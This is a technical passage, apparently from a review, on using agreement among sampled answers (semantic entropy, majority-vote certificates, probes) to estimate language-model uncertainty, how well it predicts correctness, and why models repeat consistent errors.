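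The same calculation gives a variance for the entropy, and the program keeps sampling until that variance falls below a chosen level. A question with a clear answer may therefore need only a few samples. On average across datasets, the method needed 59 percent as many samples as the estimators of Farquhar and colleagues to detect errors equally well. The advantage was larger for small samples, but at five samples per question it was often within the margin of error. The 59 percent figure excludes the 100 answers that Ciosek and colleagues generated for each training question.

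### Certifying the leading answer

Someone who only wants the result of a majority vote doesn't need a precise entropy. They need to know whether the leading answer in the sample is also the model's most probable answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, show that a fixed number of samples n is enough, with an error probability of at most ε, if

n ≥ (2/δ²) ln((k − 1)/ε)

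where k is the number of possible answers and δ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two. Suppose the shares in the example are the model's true probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the split 60, 30, 10 needs 67 samples, and the split 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 needs only 30, even though its entropy is higher.

In practice nobody knows δ beforehand, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also propose the Martingale Majority Certificate, a rule that can stop after any sample. It tracks the stake of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets before each new sample that it will match the current leader and not the runner-up. If the leader isn't more probable, the stake has at most an ε chance of ever reaching 1/ε. A parallel bet, with its own stake, sets the leader against the combined answers outside the top two. Sampling stops when both stakes have reached 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. The guarantee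 holds even with a check after every sample, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

The measured savings depended on the maximum number of samples allowed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with ε = 0.1.

| Maximum samples | Average used | Accuracy with the stopping rule | Accuracy with all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 61.6% | 61.6% |
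| 50 | 39.3 | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| 100 | 74.9 | 62.2% | 62.2% |

A quarter of the samples were unnecessary when the maximum was 100, but almost none were when it was ten, because ten samples are rarely enough to reach this level of confidence. Raising ε to 0.4 only reduced the average number of samples from 74.9 to 73.1.

The bet against all the other answers combined works poorly when a model gives many different answers. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 30 percent and fourteen others have 5 percent each. The leading answer is six times as probable as any other, but the thirteen answers below the runner-up add up to 65 percent, so the rule will rarely certify it. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) replaces this bet with an upper limit on the probability of any answer that hasn't yet appeared. With an error level of 5 percent, the limit is about 40 percent after ten samples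 and 7 percent after a hundred. The method certifies an answer once it is clearly ahead of the runner-up and a lower bound on its probability exceeds the limit.

In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the leader in 93 percent of runs when limited to 512 samples, and used about 234 on average. The earlier rule certified it in at most 0.2 percent of runs, even with 2,048 samples. On emergency-room decisions, where Qwen3-30B's answers were concentrated on a few options, CITE certified at least 98 percent of cases after about twelve samples on average. The user must choose which answer to test before sampling. Ota and colleagues leave open whether the method stays as efficient when it tests whichever answer is leading.

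Both rules assume that the samples are independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when the samples continue from the same partly written reasoning. They may be independent given that beginning, but a different beginning could have led most of them to a different answer. A certificate from such samples applies only to the answer the model favours after that beginning.

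### Graded similarity

Hard clustering treats every pair of answers as either matching or not. Kernel methods instead use a matrix of similarities between 0 and 1, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the matrix divides into independent directions. This is called the von Neumann entropy, and it comes from quantum physics. Suppose ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, and the matrix has 1/10 where two answers match and 0 where they don't. Its non-zero eigenvalues are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.90, the same as the discrete estimate.

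Partial similarity gives intermediate scores. Suppose a model gives two answers, "1998" and "1 October 1998". With clustering, the entropy is 0.69 if the judge puts them in separate clusters and zero if it puts them in the same one. If their similarity is instead scored as 0.8, the eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, go further. They multiply the square roots of an embedding similarity and an entailment score, so that two answers count as close only if both are high. Each answer then gets a degree of membership in several overlapping groups, which removes the dependence on the order of the answers. They build a matrix from the average embeddings of the groups and measure the Rényi entropy of its eigenvalues λ:

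H_α = ln(Σ λ^α) / (1 − α)

The order α controls how much small eigenvalues matter. Different values of α give the simpler scores, shown here for the eigenvalues 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At α = 0 the formula gives the logarithm of the number of clusters, 1.10. As α approaches 1 it becomes the ordinary entropy, 0.90. At α = 2 it gives −ln 0.46, or 0.78, which depends only on the sum of squared shares. For very large α it approaches −ln 0.6, or 0.51, which depends only on the majority share. The drawback is that a user has to choose the order as well as the number of groups and how sharply they divide.

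### Predicting entropy without resampling

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of this cost by predicting semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally while processing text. They trained a probe for each model as follows:

1. The model answers a question with greedy decoding, and the researchers record the hidden state at one layer and one token.
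2. The model gives ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and a program computes their discrete semantic entropy.
3. A threshold divides the questions into high and low entropy, placed so that the scores within each group vary as little as possible.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

Training the probes requires only questions, without correct answers. Kossen and colleagues tried hidden states from the end of the question and from the end of the answer. They found that the states at the end of the question already carry information about semantic entropy, so a probe can use them after a single pass through the model, without any generated text. The probes detected errors less accurately than full sampling, but they carried over to new tasks better than probes trained directly on correctness.

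A probe requires access to the model's internal states, which commercial providers often withhold. Each training label comes from clustering ten sampled answers, so the probe also learns any errors that the clustering or the small sample introduces.

### The effect of temperature and wording

A common set-up is to draw ten samples at a temperature of 1, plus one at 0.1 to judge accuracy, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* still used it in its experiments in 2026. The sampling temperature directly affects the score. Suppose a single token decides between the three answers in the example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. For the same model and question, the entropy is 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.90 at 1 and 1.04 at 2.

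Low temperatures can therefore make errors look confident. *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1 for Mistral models. The best setting has varied between experiments. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, but in one comparison in *Inv-Entropy* (2025) the detection score of semantic entropy kept rising with temperature, from 0.548 at 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that an optimised temperature worked better than fixed values of 0.5 or 1 for a Qwen model. For majority voting, *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature lies near a turning point in the curve of entropy against temperature, which a user can find without knowing the correct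 answers.

Temperature seems to change the spread of answers more than their general content. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) sampled 25 continuations of each unfinished piece of dialogue under six combinations of sampling settings. The continuations became more varied, but the cosine similarity between their average embeddings stayed above 0.94.

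The probability-weighted estimator can also take its answers from one distribution and their weights from another. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that the software that runs a model may report token probabilities from before the temperature adjustment, while the answers are sampled after it.

The wording of the question also affects the score. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that versions of a prompt with the same meaning can produce very different distributions of answers. If a model always answers "Ottawa" to one version and "Toronto" to another, each version has an entropy of zero, but an equal mix of the two has an entropy of 0.69 nats. In that paper, sampling across paraphrases improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Other tests found smaller effects. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable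 Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), ordinary paraphrases mostly left the estimate unchanged, but reordering the same evidence did change it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which used 20 survey questions, changing a prompt's meaning raised the entropy by 0.417 nats, while four kinds of change that preserved the meaning raised it by an average of 0.002.

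*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring these influences separately. It estimates the effect of wording by clustering the answers to several paraphrases, one answer per paraphrase. It estimates the effect of sampling by comparing decoding methods, and it treats gaps in the model's knowledge as a third source of uncertainty. The three estimates don't add up to the total uncertainty, because an ambiguous question can also make the answers to any single wording more varied.

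## How well agreement predicts that an answer is correct

Researchers test whether agreement predicts correctness on questions with known answers. They compute an uncertainty score without the answer key, grade the model's answers against the key, and measure how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, usually with AUROC. Results differ between models and kinds of question, and in several recent tests other methods have matched or beaten semantic entropy.

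### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, for 30 combinations of model and task. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems, with 400 test questions per set. The models had to answer in one sentence. Some of the sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few errors with them. GPT-4 graded the answers against the answer key. The table shows the average scores, with semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

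| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Naive entropy treats every wording as a separate outcome, so grouping the answers by meaning added about 0.1. The classifier was a logistic regression that predicted from the model's last hidden state whether its answer was right. It needed graded answers for training, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset from the training questions.

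P(True) asks the model to judge its own answer:

1. The model samples several answers, as it does for semantic entropy.
2. A prompt lists these answers, followed by the most probable one, and asks whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false.
3. The score is the probability that the model replies "a".

The prompt also contains up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts, so P(True) needs some known answers too. Kossen and colleagues point out that these examples can teach the model that an answer is probably wrong when the sampled alternatives vary a lot. P(True) is therefore partly a measure of agreement.

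Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across all model families and sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become competitive for very capable models. All six models date from around the time of LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023, and are much weaker than today's models. They also had to answer in one sentence, which left little room for reasoning, even on the arithmetic problems.

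Farquhar and colleagues took the result as evidence that confabulations are a main category of error. They reasoned that semantic entropy did better even though it can detect only arbitrary errors, while a classifier can learn to detect any kind, including consistent ones. But this argument holds only if the classifier is good, and theirs was trained on only 400 questions per dataset. Classifiers with more training data have since done better than semantic entropy.

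### Declining to answer

A model can use an uncertainty score to decline the questions it is least certain about. Suppose it would get 60 of 100 questions right. It declines the 20 with the highest semantic entropy, including five it would have got right. It then gets 55 of the remaining 80 right, or 69 percent. This figure is called the rejection accuracy at 80 percent. The user misses the five correct answers among the declined questions. Declining 20 questions at random would leave the accuracy at about 60 percent.

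Farquhar and colleagues summarise rejection accuracy over all cut-offs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC. Semantic entropy also had the best average AURAC. AURAC depends on the model's overall accuracy, so it is poor for comparing scores between models. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has an AURAC of about 0.9 even if it declines questions at random.

They also tested declining on the 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies by removing the claims that scored as most uncertain. Of the 150 claims, 70 percent were true. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than P(True), and did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But when more than 20 percent of the claims were removed, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest. Declining based on semantic entropy cannot remove an error that the model repeats in every sample, because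 the entropy is then zero.

### Newer models and other languages

Datta and colleagues tested four later models from the Mistral and LLaMA families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and sampled 20 answers per question. The table shows averages over the four models for 2,500 questions about capitals, many of them obscure, such as the county seat of Irion County in Texas. The last four rows are AUROCs.

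| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the models | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on the same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Classifier trained on English | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

This version of SelfCheckGPT also samples repeatedly, but it compares words instead of meanings. It measures how probable the words of the main answer are, given the words in the samples. This suits questions whose answer is a single name, and the method beat semantic entropy in all five languages. Clustering may also have hurt semantic entropy's performance, since a fixed similarity threshold can group the names of different towns together. More samples would probably not have helped, because the scores barely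 changed between 10, 15 and 20 samples.

The classifier uses the model's attention outputs at the first token of its answer. When trained on about 2,000 graded answers in the language being tested, it clearly beat both sampling methods. It did worse than semantic entropy in the other four languages when the graded answers were only in English. In the 2024 tests, a classifier also did worse on unfamiliar questions, so the case for semantic entropy is strongest where nobody has graded similar answers.

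The drop from English to the other languages varied by task. On the official-languages task, semantic entropy scored 0.68 in English and between 0.66 and 0.69 in the other languages. On multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities, it scored only 0.62 and 0.61 in English, and 0.56 or 0.57 in Hindi and Bengali, which is not much better than chance.

Agreement may predict correctness less well in very small models. Cherif tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples per question. Having the model evaluate its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.688, and agreement between the claims in its responses gave 0.638. Semantic entropy wrongly gave correct answers higher uncertainty than wrong ones. The test used only 600 responses in total, so it is weak evidence about small models in general.

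### Models that reason at length

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so extra samples take a lot of compute. It may also consider and reject several answers within one sample, so a single sample could already reveal some of its uncertainty. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice, with up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They drew ten samples per question, then repeatedly picked smaller sets from these to see how the number of samples affects the scores.

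They compared the majority share with stated confidence, a number the model gives with its answer. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer. The combined score is the mean of the majority share and the stated confidence. The table shows AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
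|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Majority share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Majority share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

One sample with a stated confidence did better than agreement between two samples in all three areas. The majority share is at a disadvantage here because with two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions tie. The combined score did better with two samples than either measure alone did with eight. The two signals were least correlated when there were few samples, and less correlated in mathematics than elsewhere. Combining them also helped most there. The exact weighting of the two hardly mattered.

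Some results differ from the averages. With eight samples, the majority share had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817), and on law (0.668 against 0.594). It was also slightly ahead in physics and engineering. The AIME result is based on only 60 problems and has a wide margin of error. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the majority share for Qwen3-30B reached only 0.597, against 0.777 for stated confidence. An AUROC that close to 0.5 means that the model was nearly as consistent when wrong as when right.

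Reasoning seems to make agreement a weaker signal of correctness. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort, using the same total number of tokens for each. Agreement was much less informative at high effort in mathematics, physics and psychology, while stated confidence remained informative. Part of the reason may be that high-effort samples are longer, so fewer fit in the same number of tokens. But the result also fits Althoubi's finding that two wrong answers are more likely to match when a model reasons first.

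Agreement sometimes predicts correctness better than stated confidence does. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), agreement had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for both models and on every dataset. It also outperformed perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's tokens were under its own predictions. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Google's small model Gemma 3 4B stated the maximum confidence for 97.7 percent of its answers on one test, although only 57.2 percent of them were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, almost chance, while a classifier on its hidden states reached 0.805. Even for reasoning models, results depend on how the confidence score is obtained. Del and colleagues tried six methods, including having the model reread its reasoning as a judge, and the AUROC in mathematics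 ranged from 0.676 to 0.738.

### When a majority share is also a probability

A measure that ranks answers well may still be poorly calibrated. Del and colleagues left calibration out of their comparison because models often use the scale badly when stating their confidence, and the majority share can take only a few values. Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In one test on GSM8K in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, this error was 0.146 for stated confidence, 0.056 for perplexity, and lower than both for agreement.

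Changing only the sampling temperature can worsen calibration. If a model is calibrated at a temperature of 1, sampling it at 0.5 usually raises the majority share without making the answer more likely to be right, so the model becomes overconfident.

### Why pretraining can produce calibration

Nobody trains a base model to give the right answer in 70 percent of samples when it is 70 percent likely to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how this can still happen. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that on a certain group of questions, the model's top answer has a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.6, and scaling up the other answers to make up the difference, changes the average loss per question by

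−0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = −0.023

When a model has this miscalibration, changing the probability of its top answer according to its confidence lowers the loss, so the model can still improve. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no such adjustment can lower the loss.

The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier work proved a similar result for simpler settings, but not for language models in general.

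Nakkiran and colleagues then ask when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model chooses one token at a time, so it can't directly make "Paris" less likely as a meaning. It has to adjust each token, starting with the first, according to how likely the response is to end up meaning "Paris", so it needs to estimate its own answer probabilities before it starts to write. They prove that if the model has these estimates at every point in the response, a small additional calculation is enough to make the adjustment.

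The condition is therefore that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so researchers can check it without an answer key. The condition is plausible for short factual questions, because Kossen and colleagues' probes could estimate semantic entropy from the end of the question alone.

Three predictions follow:

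- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated over meanings.
- Reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because it maximises a reward instead of minimising the cross-entropy loss.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break it, because the model often can't tell what it will answer until it has worked through the problem.

The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on a test built from common misconceptions, where many errors are wrong answers that the model gives repeatedly.

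### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning, and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. In total, they ran more than 650 evaluations, each on up to 10,000 questions. The table shows the main pattern.

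| Model | Direct answers | Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Almost always calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on a harder set |

The results supported the first prediction. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

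The clearest comparison for the second prediction used three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example responses, both trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, had fairly small calibration errors. The error was much larger in a third version, which was trained further with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses. This method isn't strictly reinforcement learning, so the test shows the effect of changing the training objective more than the effect of reinforcement learning itself. The prediction is also weak, because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training but doesn't rule it out. The same applies to training that rewards agreement, unless the reward also penalises misplaced confidence.

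The third prediction is easiest to see in base models. On the same mathematics problems, they were calibrated when they answered immediately and miscalibrated when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest share of the samples. If the top answer has 60 percent of the samples and is right nearly every time, the model is underconfident. Majority voting works well here, but someone who reads the share as a probability will reject many correct answers.

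They also tested the condition directly, with five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. For each model and response style, they trained a small add-on on 50 sampled answers per question to predict the model's final answers from the question alone. They then measured how far its predictions were from the model's actual answer distribution. Across the 15 combinations, the calibration error was low where the add-on predicted the answers well and high where it did not. It predicted poorly when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the three predictions do, though it covers only one family of models and one dataset.

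### What distorts the scores

A score can have a high AUROC just because a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones, and a score gives 0.9 to every easy question and 0.5 to every hard one. The score's AUROC is 0.5 within each group, which is no better than chance, but 0.81 over the whole test, because most of the right answers are to easy questions and most of the wrong ones are to hard questions. In Cherif's test, the share of wrong answers differed 37-fold between subjects, so an AUROC pooled over all of them could largely reflect which subject a question came from.

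Even a perfectly calibrated model's AUROC depends on how its confidence varies across questions. If its confidence is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, its AUROC is 0.74. If the two values are 0.99 and 0.1, its AUROC is 0.95. AUROCs from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

Recognising hard questions helps in deciding which ones to decline, but it doesn't show which of several answers to one question is right. Semantic entropy gives all answers to the same question the same score. GRPO training compares samples for the same question, so a high AUROC across questions is weak evidence that rewarding agreement will pick out the right samples.

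An agreement score can look nearly perfect if it is computed from the answer key by mistake. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the self-consistency of ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, but the measure appears to count how many of the ten samples were correct, not how many agreed. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, this count is zero but the majority share is 1. In one set of questions, all ten samples were right on 48.2 percent and all ten were wrong on 36.5 percent, so such a count will separate right from wrong answers almost by definition.

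Grading errors can raise or lower the AUROC. If they have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, they pull it towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

a is the fraction of answers graded right that are actually wrong, and b is the fraction of answers graded wrong that are actually right. If both are 10 percent, a true AUROC of 0.79 is measured as 0.73.

Datta and colleagues graded an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. This rule accepted a response that named Hancock as the seat of Houghton County, because the reference answer, Houghton, appears in the county's name. Outside English, most of the grading mistakes were correct names marked wrong because of a variant spelling. A human checked 50 Hindi answers about capitals from the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model and agreed with the rule's grade on 80 percent. Under the rule, 56 percent of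 this model's answers in the full set counted as wrong. If all the disagreements were correct answers marked wrong, about a third of the answers marked wrong were right, and the formula would raise the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.62 to 0.69. The measured AUROC for English was 0.71, so grading errors could explain much of the apparent gap between the two languages.

Grading errors inflate the AUROC when they correlate with the uncertainty score, and answer length can cause this. Farquhar and colleagues graded short phrases by word overlap with the reference answer, but used GPT-4 for sentences because the overlap was always too small. If the reference is "Portugal", a grader based on overlap would accept that single word but reject "Fado is the national music of Portugal", which is also correct, because most of its words don't match. Entropy over whole sequences also rises with length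 unless researchers correct for it. A test that combined this grader with this entropy would link long answers to both apparent errors and high uncertainty, even if every answer were correct.

Length can also be a real sign of difficulty. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, cites earlier work that uses the length of a model's reasoning as an uncertainty score. Comparing semantic entropy with length alone, on the same graded answers, would show how much sampling several answers improves predictions of correctness.

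## Wrong answers on which the samples agree

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if the model always gave the correct answer. Neither resampling nor a better formula can reveal the error, so detecting it requires information from outside the samples.

### Two questions with the same pattern of answers

Suppose a model always gives "Paris" as the capital of France and always gives "Toronto" as the capital of Canada.

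1. An agreement score depends only on how the samples divide into meaning clusters.
2. On both questions, every sample falls into a single cluster.
3. The score is therefore the same for both questions, whichever formula it uses and however many samples it has.
4. "Paris" is right and "Toronto" is wrong, so no cut-off can accept one and reject the other.

Agreement scores can fail even when the samples aren't unanimous. If the model gives a right answer to one question 90 percent of the time and a wrong answer to another 90 percent of the time, and the remaining answers divide in the same way, every agreement score has the same distribution on both questions, so its AUROC over a set of such pairs is 0.5. A program that also read the answers could reject "Toronto" only if it had information about Canada that the samples don't supply. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes the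 same argument by comparing a topic that the training data covered well with one that it hardly covered. The model gives five matching answers on each, so the entropy is zero on both, although the answers on the poorly covered topic are wrong.

Real answer distributions are rarely identical. If the model gives the wrong answer "Toronto" to one question with a probability of 98 percent and the right answer "Paris" to another with 99.99 percent, 15 samples will all agree on "Toronto" 74 percent of the time, but 300 samples will almost always include a different answer. Very large samples can therefore expose some errors that small samples miss, provided that the model gives its wrong answers slightly less consistently than its right ones.

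Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method detects consistent errors. They still counted every such error as a miss in their tests, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

### Detection tests on repeated errors

In Chakrabarti's test of long answers from Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim. A Claude model with web search checked the claims. For each false claim, an entailment model then classified 25 answers to the same prompt as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. These three classes served as the clusters, so the maximum entropy was ln 3, or 1.10.

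| Model size (parameters) | Entropy, first false claim in a run | Entropy, later false claims | First claims | Later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Chakrabarti calls this detector blindness and explains it by comparing the model M with a stronger model O. For each candidate token x, the gap between them is δ(x) = ln P_M(x) − ln P_O(x). Averaged over M's own predictions, the squared gap splits into two parts:

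E[δ²] = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The mean and spread of the gap both depend on O's probabilities, while M's own entropy affects only the mean. M can therefore have the same probabilities at two points in a text and be much further from O at one of them. This is the Paris and Toronto argument applied to single tokens. When a false claim begins, M's entropy jumps and then falls by half within one token, while the mean and spread of the gap take three to five tokens to fall by half.

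The test is weaker evidence about repeated errors than its name suggests. If none of the 25 answers mentions a claim, all the verdicts are "neither" and the entropy is zero, even though the model never repeated the claim. The comparison also includes no true claims, so it shows that later false claims have lower entropy, but not that their entropy is similar to that of true claims.

Tan and colleagues built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one in which all the wrong answers were consistent errors and one in which they were all inconsistent. The table shows AUROCs, averaged here over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions.

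| Score | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Classifier trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors by their agreement and then scored them by agreement. The AUROC falls below 0.5 because some correct answers vary. If every wrong answer has zero entropy and 10 percent of the right ones have more, it is 0.45. The classifier results are more informative because the classifiers use the model's hidden states, which evidently differ somewhat between consistent errors and correct answers, though less than between inconsistent errors and correct answers. The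 classifiers needed graded answers for training.

### How common consistent errors are

A rate of consistent errors can mean the share of a model's errors that it repeats across samples, or the share of its unanimous answers that are wrong. The first shows how many of the model's errors an agreement score will miss. Someone who sees ten matching answers and wants to know how likely they are to be wrong needs the second.

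Li and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that ten samples were identical in about 12 percent of the errors. The share would be higher if it included errors that the model repeated in different words. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions repeated the same invented name or other entity in 68.4 percent of their confident errors. This figure leaves out errors the models were unsure of, so the share of all errors would be lower.

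Ma and colleagues report that nearly half of unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. Their results imply that about 44 percent of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25 percent on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were about 23 and 14 percent.

The share of errors that are consistent seems to grow with model size. Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but as many consistent errors or slightly more. Unanimous answers can still become more reliable as models grow. For example, a small model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, 50 of them unanimously, and 10 of its 40 errors might be unanimous. A larger model might answer 80 correctly, 75 of them unanimously, and 10 of its 20 errors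 might be unanimous. The share of errors that are unanimous would double from 25 to 50 percent, but the share of unanimous answers that are wrong would fall from 17 to 12 percent.

The count also depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. If a single token decides the answer and the wrong token has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, its probability at 0.5 is 0.988. Fifteen samples then all agree 83 percent of the time, versus 21 percent at a temperature of 1. Some of these consistent errors might therefore have been inconsistent at a higher temperature.

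In long answers, model size has a mixed effect. Chakrabarti studied answers containing both true and false claims. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the next claim was false 80 percent of the time after a false claim and 74 percent of the time after a true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50 and 29 percent. The larger model made fewer false claims, but each one raised the risk that the next claim would be false by 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smallest model. The average number of false claims after the first still fell from 6.0 to 2.2 (see the table above).

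### Why a model repeats an error

Models learn some wrong answers from misconceptions in their training text. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of such misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the average semantic entropy on these questions was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060). Semantic entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58, while classifiers using the models' internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92.

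Reasoning can also lead many samples to the same mistake. If a word problem requires subtracting two distances and the model tends to leave one out, differently worded solutions will end with the same wrong number. This would fit Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often when a model reasons first.

An ambiguous question can produce a consistent error if the model always picks one reading and the answer key uses another. Asked when the first Olympic Games took place, a model might always answer 776 BC, while the key has 1896, the year of the first modern Games. The grader would mark every sample wrong, although the fault lies in the question or the key. If the model switched between the two readings, the semantic entropy of its answers would be higher.

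Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can narrow the range of a model's answers. *The Alignment Paradox* reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Post-training raised the model's confidence to at least 0.95 on thousands of errors. Even when the prompt had no chat formatting, the tuned models made many more confident errors than the base models, so the cause seems to be the changed weights. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that post-training can break calibration.

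The relative importance of these causes is unknown. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from fine-tuning as possible explanations and call for controlled experiments to test them.

### Asking the question in different words

A model may repeat a wrong answer only because every sample uses the same prompt. In that case, dividing the same number of samples among several wordings of the prompt may produce a different answer.

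*Mapping from Meaning* tests this trade with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. With six samples per question on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.756 when all the samples used one wording and 0.803 when each used a different wording. With twelve samples, the AUROC was 0.801 for one wording and 0.831 for four wordings sampled three times each. The gains were smaller on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where spreading six samples over six wordings raised the AUROC from 0.602 to 0.620.

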